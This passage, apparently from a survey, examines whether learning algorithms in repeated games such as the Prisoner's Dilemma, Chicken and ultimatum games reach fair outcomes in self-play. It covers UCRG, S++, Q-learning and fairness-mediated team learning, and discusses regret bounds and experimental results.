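Tossou and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the jump in the egalitarian solution near a tie. But having to learn security values seems to be enough to cause the slow rate, even in a game like Game A, which has no such jump.

Suppose player 1's average payoff at (D,D) is either 0.3 or 0.3 + e. The difference changes player 1's security value by e, which shifts about e/2 from player 2 to player 1 in the egalitarian solution. Copies that don't know which case they are in must give one player about e/4 too little per round in at least one of the cases. To find out, they have to play (D,D) about 1/e² times, and each time both get roughly 0.63 less than under the egalitarian solution. These are the same two losses as before, so balancing them again gives a total loss on the order of T^(2/3).

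Tossou and colleagues leave open whether copies could learn the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in a similar way. Unlike the egalitarian solution, neither jumps at a near-tie. But both measure gains from the disagreement point, so if that point is the pair of security values, the argument about (D,D) applies to them as well. Switching to a smoother bargaining rule therefore probably wouldn't restore the √T rate, but using a disagreement point that the players already know might.

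### Two experiments

Tossou and colleagues compared UCRG with explore-then-commit, a common heuristic that plays every joint action a set number of times, computes the egalitarian plan from the average rewards, and then follows it. Their version repeats this process in successive epochs. They ran each algorithm against a copy of itself for 100,000 rounds, with 50 trials per game and rewards that were always 0 or 1.

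One game was a two-action version of the hard example, without the better joint action. Player 1 averages 0.5 whatever the players do, while player 2 averages 1 at one joint action and 0.5 elsewhere. The other game was rock-paper-scissors with average payoffs of 3/4 for a win, 1/4 for a loss and 5/8 for a tie. Taking turns winning would average only 1/2, so two copies do best by tying every time.

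UCRG had lower regret in both games. In the first, explore-then-commit's regret could grow in proportion to the number of rounds, meaning it didn't reliably get closer to the fair outcome. This is probably because player 1's average payoffs are never exactly equal in a finite sample. Whenever another joint action looks slightly better for player 1, the heuristic treats the difference as real and moves player 2 away from its payoff of 1. More data makes the apparent differences smaller but doesn't remove them. UCRG is designed to handle this by tolerating near-ties.

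The experiments support that part of the design, but they test little else. Tossou and colleagues also say that the results confirm their theoretical bounds, but in rock-paper-scissors the regret could hardly have exceeded the upper bound, however badly UCRG played. At 100,000 rounds, that bound allows a shortfall of about 0.64 a round, and a player who lost every round would fall short by only 0.375.

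The two games also don't require turn-taking, because in both the copies can reach the egalitarian solution by repeating a single joint action. In the first game, that solution gives player 1 no gain. A game like Game A or Chicken, where fairness depends on playing two joint actions in the right proportion, would have been a harder test.

### What the copies have to know

UCRG works only for two players, and each must see both players' rewards. If each copy saw only its own rewards, the two would form different estimates and might compute different plans. One could then play its half of (C,D) while the other played its half of (D,C), producing (C,C) or (D,D). Tossou and colleagues mention earlier algorithms by Crandall and Goodrich and by Stimpson and Goodrich that need only a player's own rewards, but these assume rewards without noise and have no guarantees for a finite number of rounds.

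Each copy must also know whether it is facing another copy. Against anyone else, a player uses only the part of UCRG that estimates its safest strategy, and its total shortfall from its security value is then at most of order √T. Tossou and colleagues say in a footnote that extending UCRG to an unknown opponent is trivial, because the algorithm can check whether the opponent is a copy. A copy's moves are predictable, so a single unexpected move would show that the opponent is not one. But an opponent that knew the algorithm could imitate a copy until it would gain more by deviating. UCRG has no punishments to deter this, unlike Foolproof Cooperative Learning, which DiGiovanni and Zell describe as going beyond self-play to discourage players who don't pursue the egalitarian solution.

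Later research relaxes some of these assumptions, usually by giving up another part of the problem. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) covers players who start without knowing the payoffs and observe the ones they receive, but it examines whether they approach an equilibrium of the stage game, which in Game A is mutual defection. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) is about how fast players can minimise external regret in general games. Their average play then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint actions that no player would want to abandon for a single fixed action. In Game A, this set also contains only mutual defection.

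Other work keeps the fairness objective but has one learner decide for everyone. In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024), a learner repeatedly picks one option that affects N agents and tries to maximise the geometric mean of their rewards, which is the Nash rule with everyone's disagreement payoff set to zero. The best possible regret over T rounds grows as T^((N−1)/N), which is √T for two agents, T^(2/3) for three and T^(0.9) for ten.

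Small errors can also have a large effect here. If nine agents get 1 and the tenth gets 0, the geometric mean is 0, but raising the tenth agent's reward to 0.001 raises the mean to about 0.5. With two agents, the rate is the ordinary √T. This fits the idea that learning the disagreement point is part of what slows UCRG down.

*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) instead maximises the total reward while guaranteeing each agent a minimum. This resembles the rule that maximises the sum while giving each player at least their security value, except that the minimum is given as part of the problem, so the learner doesn't have to discover what each agent could secure alone.

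*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) comes closer to studying separate learners. Its agents can communicate only a little, so they may hold different estimates of the fair plan at the same time. But each agent's reward depends only on its own choice, so the agents have no conflict like the one in Game A. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a related fairness measure for a single learner and lists cooperating and competing agents as an open problem.

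### A regret that allows for reactions

UCRG takes its target from bargaining theory. Another approach lets each player pursue its own payoff but judges the player by a measure of regret that accounts for opponents' reactions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, *repeated policy regret*, in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. It compares what a player earned with what it would have earned under the best alternative strategy if its opponents had responded to the changed history in their usual way.

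Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.6, mutual defection pays 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Two players who both use tit-for-tat earn 0.6 each, but each has an external regret of 0.4 a round. Repeated policy regret accounts for the retaliation that defection would have brought. The best alternative is then to cooperate until the last round and defect in that round, which gains 0.4 in total, however long the game is.

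No algorithm can keep this regret low against every opponent. Liu and colleagues describe an opponent that either copies or reverses the player's first move in the second round, then repeats that move forever. The opponent's own first move determines which it does. The player must make its first move before it knows, and a wrong guess lowers its payoff in every later round. They show that to rule out such cases, the opponents' memory must be imperfect. The alternative strategies that the player compares itself with must also have imperfect memory and must not change too quickly.

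Memory limits can also rule out the threats that make cooperation possible. One of the algorithms minimises a simpler, local version of the regret, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time. With two players, its guarantee requires that an opponent's probability of cooperating differ by at most 1/15 between any two histories, whereas tit-for-tat's probability drops from 1 to 0 after a defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a drop of 1/15 in the opponent's cooperation lowers a defector's payoff by about 0.05 in the next round, and the effect fades quickly. Defecting gains at least 0.2 immediately, so such a weak reaction can't deter it. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions, but its guarantee requires opponents who change their strategies slowly and keep some randomness in their play.

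Liu and colleagues tested the local version in Stag Hunt, where two players get 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. They ran 10,000 simulations from random starting strategies, with players who remembered one, two or three rounds, and report that minimising the new regret led to the better equilibrium more often. Cooperation is easier here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player gains by switching to hares when both are hunting the stag.

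The resulting outcome is better and also equal, but it is equal only because each equilibrium of Stag Hunt gives both players the same payoff. Liu and colleagues prove that when all players have low repeated policy regret, repeating their strategies gives an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, with limits on how players may deviate. But the folk theorem shows that equilibria of a repeated game can give players very unequal payoffs.

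Low regret doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two players defect in every round regardless of what the other has done, neither could have earned more by behaving differently, so both have zero repeated policy regret. Liu and colleagues suggest their measure might help select an equilibrium in games with particular payoffs, but leave that to future work.

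## Do learners that only seek their own payoff become fair in self-play?

Two copies of UCRG approach the egalitarian solution because UCRG is designed to target it. Most learning algorithms have no such target and adjust their behaviour to earn more for themselves, so any fairness between two copies has to come from the learning rule or from the game.

It is hard to tell which of these is responsible when the game is symmetric. Two copies of one program have the same expected payoff, whatever the program does. Their averages over many trials will be equal even if one copy takes everything in each trial, as long as chance decides which one. To find out whether learners are fair, a researcher has to examine individual runs or use games where the players' positions differ.

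### Starting high and settling for less

Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, studied the S-algorithm, a learner that observes only its own actions and payoffs and so cannot compute a fair division. It keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff it currently accepts.

1. *Choose an action.* If its last payoff was at least as high as its aspiration, it repeats its last action. Otherwise it picks an action at random.
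2. *Adjust the aspiration.* It moves its aspiration towards the payoff it has just received. The new aspiration is λ × (old aspiration) + (1 − λ) × (payoff), where λ is a number slightly below 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. If both copies start with an aspiration of 1, at least one is always dissatisfied and trying random actions, because no joint action pays both of them 1. They average about 0.4 a round, so their aspirations drift down. Once both aspirations have fallen to 0.6, mutual cooperation satisfies both copies, and the first time they both cooperate, they continue to do so forever. Mutual defection wouldn't satisfy them until their aspirations had fallen to 0.2.

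If the copies had started with aspirations of 0.2, they would have accepted mutual defection the first time it came up. When their aspirations start high, the efficient joint actions are the first to satisfy both copies.

The descent also has to be slow, or the copies may not find a good joint action before worse ones become acceptable. An aspiration can fall by at most (1 − λ)(h − l) in one round, where h and l are the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Suppose the copies will accept anything within ε of efficient. Their aspirations then spend at least N = ε/((1 − λ)(h − l)) rounds in the range where only such outcomes satisfy both. If the game has k joint actions and a suitable one always has at least a 1/k chance of coming up, the copies settle on one with a probability of at least

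1 − (1 − 1/k)^N.

With ε = 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this guarantee is 25 per cent for λ = 0.9, 94 per cent for λ = 0.99 and close to 100 per cent for λ = 0.999. The guarantee doesn't cover every game. If an action gives a fairly good payoff whatever the other player does, a player can become satisfied with it and stop exploring before the copies find anything better.

Crandall and Goodrich also use a limited notion of efficiency, because they compare outcomes only with single joint actions. A satisfied copy repeats its last action, so two copies can't settle into taking turns. In the version of Chicken used earlier, both usually end up swerving and get 0.5 each, when they could get 0.625 each by alternating.

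The outcome of self-play doesn't have to be fair, either. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. In Crandall and Goodrich's version, the two good outcomes pay (4, 3) and (3, 4). The copies stay permanently at whichever one they reach first, which depends on chance.

Crandall and Goodrich also tested a version with "trembles", in which a satisfied copy can raise its aspiration above the highest payoff it has seen, which restarts the search. This version settled on each of the two good outcomes half of the time, the same proportions as in Littman and Stone's algorithm. But each copy trembled with a probability of 0.001 per round, so the pair stayed at one outcome for about 500 rounds on average. By the end of such a stretch, the favoured copy is about 500 points ahead, and the next stretch is equally likely to favour either copy.

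Crandall and Goodrich call such results fair in the sense that payoffs reflect bargaining power, which depends mostly on what a player gets while it is dissatisfied. For the S-algorithm, that is roughly the payoff from random play. In Game A, random play averages 0.75 for player 1 and 0.725 for player 2, well above the security values of 0.3. An outcome can therefore be fair in this sense without being the egalitarian solution.

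### From M-Qubed to S++

Crandall and Goodrich later developed M-Qubed, which, unlike the S-algorithm, takes the other player's behaviour into account. It adapts Q-learning, in which a learner keeps a table estimating how much each action will earn in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Pedersen and Crandall, in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, write that Crandall and Goodrich's Q-learner can learn both to cooperate and to compete because of its exploration policy. They add that the learner learns slowly and that its exploration policy is hard to build into neural networks. Their experiments support earlier findings that networks that explore in the usual way, by occasionally choosing at random, often learn short-sighted strategies.

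Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, designed S++ to learn faster. S++ chooses between strategies, called experts, rather than choosing actions directly. It prepares these experts in advance, using its knowledge of both players' payoffs. It first lists plans that repeat one joint action or cycle through two, and keeps those that give each player more than their security value. It then builds two kinds of expert.

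- *Leaders* play their half of a plan. If the other player profits by departing from the plan, the leader punishes it until the profit is gone.
- *Followers* go along with a plan that the other player seems to be enforcing. One follower instead plays a best response to the other's recent behaviour, and another plays the safest strategy.

Each expert has a "potential", the payoff it could realistically bring. S++ starts with an aspiration equal to the highest potential and moves it towards the payoffs it receives, as the S-algorithm does. It considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration. S++ keeps using an expert whose payoffs meet the aspiration. If they fall short, S++ becomes likely to switch to another expert at random.

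In Chicken, each copy's most ambitious leader always goes straight. Two copies that both try this will crash, their aspirations will fall, and less ambitious plans, including turn-taking, will become eligible. Nothing in S++ makes it care about the other copy's payoff. The copies compromise only because each prevents the other from getting what it first aims for. (A bully that never lowers its demands can take advantage of this.)

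Crandall tested the method on ten small games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes. He measured "disappointment", which is regret against the learner's best expert. Like Liu and colleagues' measure, it allows for the opponent's reactions. The original S, which chose between the same experts without the restriction on potential, had an average disappointment of about 0.05 after 1,000 rounds of self-play. S and three other algorithms earned more in self-play with the restriction than without it. In a tournament of eight algorithms on 50 random games, S++ matched M-Qubed's long-run payoffs and did much better in the first 1,000 rounds.

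These are good results for efficiency, but Crandall reports self-play only as an average payoff across all ten games, which can hide an unfair split between the players. In the Offset Game, for example, each player has two actions. One joint action gives payoffs of (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and the other two give both players nothing. If the copies take turns winning, each averages 0.5 per round, but the average over the two is also 0.5 if one copy wins every round. S++ has a plan for taking turns in this game and may well use it, but we can't tell from the reported figures.

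### How often do learners reach the fairest outcome?

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, did measure fairness. Their games had two players with two actions each, and each player ranked the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). They scored a play as *welfare-optimal* if the sum of the players' payoffs was within 5 per cent of the highest sum the game allows, and as *fairness-optimal* if the product was within 5 per cent of the highest product. The outcomes (4, 2) and (3, 3) have the same sum, but their products are 8 and 9, so only (3, 3) would count as fairness-optimal if both were available.

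The five algorithms learn in different ways:

- JAL estimates how often the other player takes each action, and responds to that.
- CJAL does the same, but lets its estimates depend on its own action.
- WoLF-PHC adjusts its own action probabilities in small steps, and takes larger steps when it seems to be losing.
- Regret matching favours actions that would have done better in the past.
- Nash-Q learns everyone's payoffs and plays an equilibrium of the stage game.

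Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran learning algorithms in mixed groups to see how they perform with unfamiliar partners. A game is called "no-conflict" if the same outcome is best for both players, and "conflict" otherwise.

| Algorithm | No-conflict games: fairness-optimal | Conflict games: welfare-optimal | Conflict games: fairness-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJAL | 99.0% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| JAL | 99.2% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
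| WoLF-PHC | 96.4% | 69.9% | 61.4% |
| Regret matching | 94.6% | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Nash-Q | 99.4% | 69.5% | 61.0% |

Selfish learners almost always reach the fairest outcome when it is also the best outcome for each of them, but they miss it in nearly four plays out of ten when their interests conflict. In the conflict games, CJAL ranks first and Nash-Q last on both measures, although Nash-Q ranks first in the no-conflict games. The best and worst algorithms differ by only 1.5 percentage points on fairness in conflict games, so the choice of algorithm matters much less than the type of game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy conclude that no algorithm is clearly the best.

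Their fairness score has two weaknesses. First, it multiplies raw payoffs instead of gains over a disagreement point, so (4, 1) and (2, 2) get the same score even though the second player gets its worst possible outcome in (4, 1).

The score also can't detect turn-taking. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy average each player's action probabilities over the last fifth of the play, then compute the payoffs as though the players had randomised independently. In Chicken with ranked payoffs, a crash is worth 1, swerving alone 2, both swerving 3, and going straight alone 4. Drivers who alternate perfectly get 3 each, for a product of 9, the highest possible. But each goes straight half the time, and drivers who did that independently would get only 2.5 each, for a product of 6.25, so the score would count perfect alternation as a failure.

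### Equal payoffs without turn-taking

An average can also make learners appear to take turns when they haven't learned to. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the Honey-Jar Game. In each of many episodes, two to ten players compete to reach a single prize. A player who arrives alone takes the whole prize. If several but not all players arrive together, each gets a small fixed share. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

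Ideally, the players take turns winning, so that each of the n players wins once in every n episodes. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this Perfect Alternation. They propose six measures of how close a sequence of winners comes to it, and convert the results into an equivalent number of players taking perfect turns.

Nearly equal total payoffs don't show that players are taking turns. If ten players each have an equal chance of being the only winner in every episode, each will have won about 1,000 times after 10,000 episodes, give or take 30 or so. Under perfect rotation, each player would win every tenth episode, but with random winners a player has about a 12 per cent chance of waiting more than 20 episodes for its next win.

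Papadopoulos and colleagues compared Q-learners with players who act at random. The Q-learners often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on reward fairness, but they did worse than random play on all six measures of alternation. They fell short by 34 to 74 per cent on one measure and by up to 92 per cent on another. With ten players, the learners alternated about as well as if only two of the ten had been taking perfect turns.

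Giving the learners a memory of earlier episodes changed this pattern, but they could still do worse than random play. On the measure with the largest shortfalls, learners without memory scored 20 per cent below random play with two players and 92 per cent below it with ten. Learners with memory did worst with five players, scoring 76 per cent below random play, but were only 10 per cent below it with ten.

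Papadopoulos and colleagues chose Q-learning, a very simple method, as a baseline, so more capable learners might do better. People can do better, at least in pairs. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two people repeatedly competed for the better of two rewards and got nothing if they both chose the same one. Turn-taking was much more common when each person could see the other moving towards a reward before either had committed, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

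Comparing fairness scores with chance is useful in other games too, because a score of 0.9 is impressive only if players who learn nothing would score much lower.

### Memory, patience and learning speed

Whether Q-learners cooperate depends heavily on two settings. After taking action a in situation s, a Q-learner updates its estimate Q(s, a) to

(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation).

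The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, so a learner with a low α has a long memory. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count, so a learner with a high γ is patient.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how two Q-learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma as their memory and patience vary. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.2 and the other player gets −0.2. Learners with long memories and a lot of patience cooperate most of the time. They sustain cooperation with "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating an action that went well and changing one that didn't. Learners with long memories but little patience still cooperate to some extent. With all other settings, both learners end up defecting.

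The two learners' payoffs are nearly equal almost everywhere, including where both defect and get nothing, so equal payoffs don't show that the learners have achieved anything together. Near the boundaries between these kinds of behaviour, however, one learner does much better than the other. Symmetry doesn't prevent this, because it equalises only their *expected* payoffs.

Learning speed can also matter, and identical learners may be at a disadvantage. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 selfish learners that all play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. When a player cooperates, it loses 0.5 and the other player gains 1. Each strategy is a pair of probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player cooperated and one for cooperating after it defected. At every step, each learner changes these probabilities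 in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest.

A learner gains by cooperating only if this makes others cooperate enough in return. Here, the benefit of a partner's cooperation is twice the cost of cooperating, so a learner gains by cooperating more if its partner is over 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. With a less responsive partner, the learner gains by cooperating less.

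When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. Varying the learning rates made the population cooperative, with payoffs close to the best possible. Its members nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections. In both cases, learners first became very unforgiving. With varied rates, the slow learners were still responding strongly to cooperation at that point, which gave the others a reason to cooperate with them.

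This suggests that testing a learning rule on copies with identical settings may underestimate how cooperative it can be. But these learners adapted to a whole population, so two copies with different learning rates might not cooperate. The study also provides little evidence about fairness, because learners that all adopt the same strategy get the same payoff whether that strategy is good or bad.

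### Unequal positions

Eight of Crandall's ten games are symmetric, as are the Honey-Jar Game and the Prisoner's Dilemmas above. One of Crandall's two exceptions is the Tricky Game:

| | Column: c | Column: d |
|---|---|---|
| Row: a | 0, 1 | 1, 0.67 |
| Row: b | 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 |

Both security values are 0.33. To reach the egalitarian solution, the players must play (a,d) in three rounds out of four and (a,c) in the other, which gives each of them an average of about 0.75. S++ has no expert for this, because its plans cycle through at most two rounds. It can aim for (a,d) in every round, which gives payoffs of 1 and 0.67, or for alternating between (a,d) and (a,c), which gives average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.83. A designer could fix this by allowing longer cycles. Crandall left them out because they might be too complicated for other learners to recognise, especially in a short game.

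Bargaining games are a more direct test, because the rules often give one player an advantage. Suppose two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and get nothing if they don't agree before a deadline. In theory, the player who makes the last offer can claim almost everything, since the other gains more by accepting a little than by refusing.

Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to make offers and another to decide which offers to accept. In some negotiations the players had several items to divide and valued them differently, so splitting every item equally could be wasteful. For example, if one player puts 80 per cent of its value on the first of two items and the other puts 80 per cent on the second, splitting both items equally gives each player 50 per cent of its maximum, while giving each player its preferred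 item gives both 80 per cent.

Chang reports that the networks learned to cooperate in self-play in a version of the game where players could accrue interest. They also sometimes obtained fairer divisions by making threats that a rational player would not carry out, such as refusing an offer that is better than nothing. These results are stronger evidence of fairness than equal payoffs in a symmetric game, because theory predicts an unequal division. But the self-play result may be partly due to the interest rule rather than the learning method.

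In the ultimatum game, one player, the offerer, proposes a division, and the other, the accepter, can accept or reject it but can't make a counter-offer. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies a repeated version with two possible offers, half of the sum or a small share. The accepter states the minimum it wants at the same time as the offerer makes the offer. If the small share is 0.1, the payoffs are as follows, with the offerer's first.

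| | Accepter demands half | Accepter demands 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offerer offers half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Offerer offers 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |

In a single round, evolution favours small offers and small demands. In the repeated game, each player can respond to the other's last move. A "complier" offers what the accepter last demanded or, as accepter, demands what the offerer last gave. In the first round, compliers offer or demand half. Mandal and colleagues ask which pairs of strategies that divide the sum equally can survive when a few unfair players appear.

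In research on self-play, whether these learners become fair depends on how long they expect to keep meeting. In short games, equal division can survive if both players are compliers. In longer games, equal division requires a complying offerer and a *firm* accepter, who demands half in every round.

A complying accepter is too soft for a long game. An offerer who always offers 0.1 gets nothing in the first round, but the accepter then lowers its demand, and the offerer gets 0.9 in every later round. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the offerer averages 0.9δ. This is more than the 0.5 it would get by being fair if δ is above about 0.56, or an expected length of more than 2.25 rounds. Against a firm accepter, the same offerer gets nothing however long the game lasts.

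The offerer can't be too generous, either. If it always offers half, an accepter loses nothing by demanding only 0.1. Once such accepters are common, offering 0.1 becomes profitable. A complying offerer prevents this by responding to a low demand with a low offer.

Patience therefore has a different effect here than on Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it supports cooperation. In the ultimatum game, a longer future also gives an unfair offerer more reason to wait after a refusal for the accepter to give in. The two models aren't directly comparable, though, because in Mandal and colleagues' model strategies spread or die out in a population, while individual players don't learn.

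The equal split in this game also isn't the egalitarian solution, which is to alternate between equal and unequal divisions, giving the offerer an average of 0.7 and the accepter 0.3. The offerer can guarantee itself 0.5 by always offering half, whatever the accepter demands, while the accepter can guarantee itself only 0.1. Relative to these security values, the equal split gives the accepter a gain of 0.4 and the offerer none, while alternating gives each a gain of 0.2.

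## What changes when learners are rewarded for fairness?

In UCRG, the designer uses fairness as a benchmark by targeting the egalitarian solution, but each copy's payoff is still only its own reward. A designer can instead build fairness into what a learner maximises, so that an unequal or unkind outcome counts for less than the learner's own reward from it.

Economists distinguish objective payoffs, such as money, from subjective payoffs, which are what a player tries to maximise (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*). If the subjective payoffs include a dislike of inequality, an egalitarian solution calculated from them counts that dislike twice. It is clearer to judge outcomes by objective payoffs and to use "utility" only for subjective ones.

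### Kindness and inequality

People often help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are mean to them, especially when little money is at stake. In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin defined a *fairness equilibrium*, in which players respond to each other's kindness or meanness as well as to their own material payoffs.

*Fairness in Repeated Games* applies a version of this idea to games with a known last round, where the total stakes are large but each round is worth very little. It finds that cooperating in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium, although selfish players would always defect. If defecting in the last round gains only a penny, a player who values returning the other's kindness at more than a penny will cooperate. This removes the certain defection at the end that would undermine cooperation in earlier rounds.

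Players also repay meanness, so a fairness equilibrium can be bad for both players. In a single low-stakes round of Chicken, two drivers might both go straight out of spite, each expecting the other to do the same. Each would get 0, less than their security value of 0.25. Rabin shows that players can't keep repeating an outcome like this in equilibrium if the total stakes are large enough.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, leave intentions out and look only at payoffs. If a player gets x and the other gets y, the player's utility is

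x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The number α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead. Economists call this *inequity aversion*.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6, mutual defection pays each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. With inequity-aversion weights α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the lone defector's utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it would get by cooperating. The lone cooperator's utility is −0.8, which is less than the 0.2 it would get by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria of a single round, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Inequity aversion therefore makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

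Inequity aversion can also discourage turn-taking. In Chicken, with the same α and β, the driver who goes straight has a utility of 0.625 and the one who swerves has −0.35. Taking turns gives each driver an average utility of about 0.14, compared with 0.5 if both always swerve. The drivers would therefore prefer to swerve every time, although taking turns would give each of them a higher average payoff. This happens because the formula compares payoffs within each round. A learner that compares long-run averages doesn't have this problem.

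### One fair-minded learner is often enough

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with *fairness-mediated team learning* (FMTL), a rule that compares long-run averages. Their players choose between two actions, C and D, and respond only to what happened in the previous round. A strategy consists of five probabilities of playing C, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible joint actions in the previous round.

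Both players start with random strategies. At each step, a learner considers a small random change to its strategy and asks how the new version would do against the other player's current strategy in a very long game. A selfish learner accepts the change if its own payoff would rise. An FMTL learner has two objectives, raising the total of the two payoffs and narrowing the gap between them, and it judges each change by one of them. It chooses the total with probability

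ω = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the current gap between the players' payoffs and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, it always works on the total when there is no gap. If the gap is 0.1, it works on the total 61 per cent of the time, and if the gap is 0.3, only 1 per cent of the time.

One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6 per cent of 100,000 runs, and nearly all the other runs ended in defection. When an FMTL learner replaced one of them, the pair cooperated almost every time.

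The pair can learn to cooperate even if both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal at first, so the FMTL learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. The selfish learner gains from this and has no reason to change. But this makes their payoffs unequal, so the FMTL learner moves towards strategies that cooperate mainly in return for cooperation. Once it rewards cooperation enough, the selfish learner does better by cooperating too. The FMTL learner's payoff falls early on, but both players end with higher payoffs than they started with.

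The table gives the share of runs that ended close to an efficient or a fair outcome in each type of game. It comes from the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021). When one learner used FMTL, the outcome was fair in over 99 per cent of runs in every game, so the table has no column for fair outcomes with FMTL.

| Game | Efficient: two selfish learners | Efficient: FMTL and selfish | Fair: two selfish learners |
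|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, as above | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, turn-taking is best | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator lowers the total | 3% | 20% | over 99% |
| Stag Hunt, a lone cooperator raises the total | 63% | 90% | over 99% |
| Stag Hunt, a lone cooperator lowers the total | 38% | 60% | over 99% |
| Chicken, mutual C is best | 25% | 98% | 27% |
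| Chicken, turn-taking is best | over 99% | over 99% | 22% |
| Battle of the Sexes (symmetric form) | over 99% | over 99% | 32% |

Two selfish learners are perfectly fair to each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma only because both usually defect. Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are more revealing. In the version of Chicken where turn-taking is best, a driver who goes straight alone gets 9 and the other gets 0. Two selfish learners often settle into a pattern where the same driver gets the 9 every time, which is efficient but about as unfair as the game allows. When one player is an FMTL learner, the two usually alternate and average 4.5 each.

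FMTL works less well when a lone cooperator lowers the total payoff. In one such Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A player who starts cooperating alone reduces the total from 6 to 5, so an FMTL learner has no reason to try it. Even two FMTL learners can't escape mutual defection here, because each changes its strategy separately. FMTL helps in these games only by making players less likely to reach mutual defection from a random start.

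### Equal is not always fair

The games in the table are symmetric, so equal payoffs are a natural measure of fairness. McAvoy and colleagues also tried an asymmetric game. Each player loses 1 by cooperating, but player 1's cooperation gives player 2 a benefit of 2, while player 2's gives player 1 a benefit of 5. If both cooperate, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. The highest equal payoff they can get is 1.5 each, which requires player 2 to defect half the time.

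McAvoy and colleagues consider plain FMTL unsuitable here because it aims for equality, which in their view no longer measures fairness. They modified it to compare the players' payoffs with what they would get if they swapped strategies. Mutual cooperation passes this test, since swapping two identical strategies changes nothing. With this change, over 99 per cent of runs against a selfish learner reached an outcome that was efficient and, by this test, fair.

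But choosing the modified rule favors one side of the dispute over which division is fair. Both security values are 0, so the egalitarian solution gives each player 1.5, while the Nash bargaining solution gives (4, 1), the same as mutual cooperation. A designer who preferred the egalitarian solution would therefore have preferred the original rule.

### Do people learn like this?

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Mutual cooperation paid €0.30 each, mutual defection paid €0.10 each, and a lone defector got €0.50 while the other player got nothing. In one version, the program was "extortionate" and played so that its gain over €0.10 was about three times the student's. In another, it was "generous" and played so that its shortfall from €0.30 was about three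 times the student's.

Against the extortionate program, a student who always cooperated would have earned about 9 cents a round more than one who always defected. Against the generous program, the difference would have been about 8 cents. Selfish learners should therefore learn to cooperate with both. Students cooperated 31 per cent of the time with each program in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous program but only 33 per cent with the extortionate one. In simulations, an FMTL learner also learned to cooperate fully only with the generous program.

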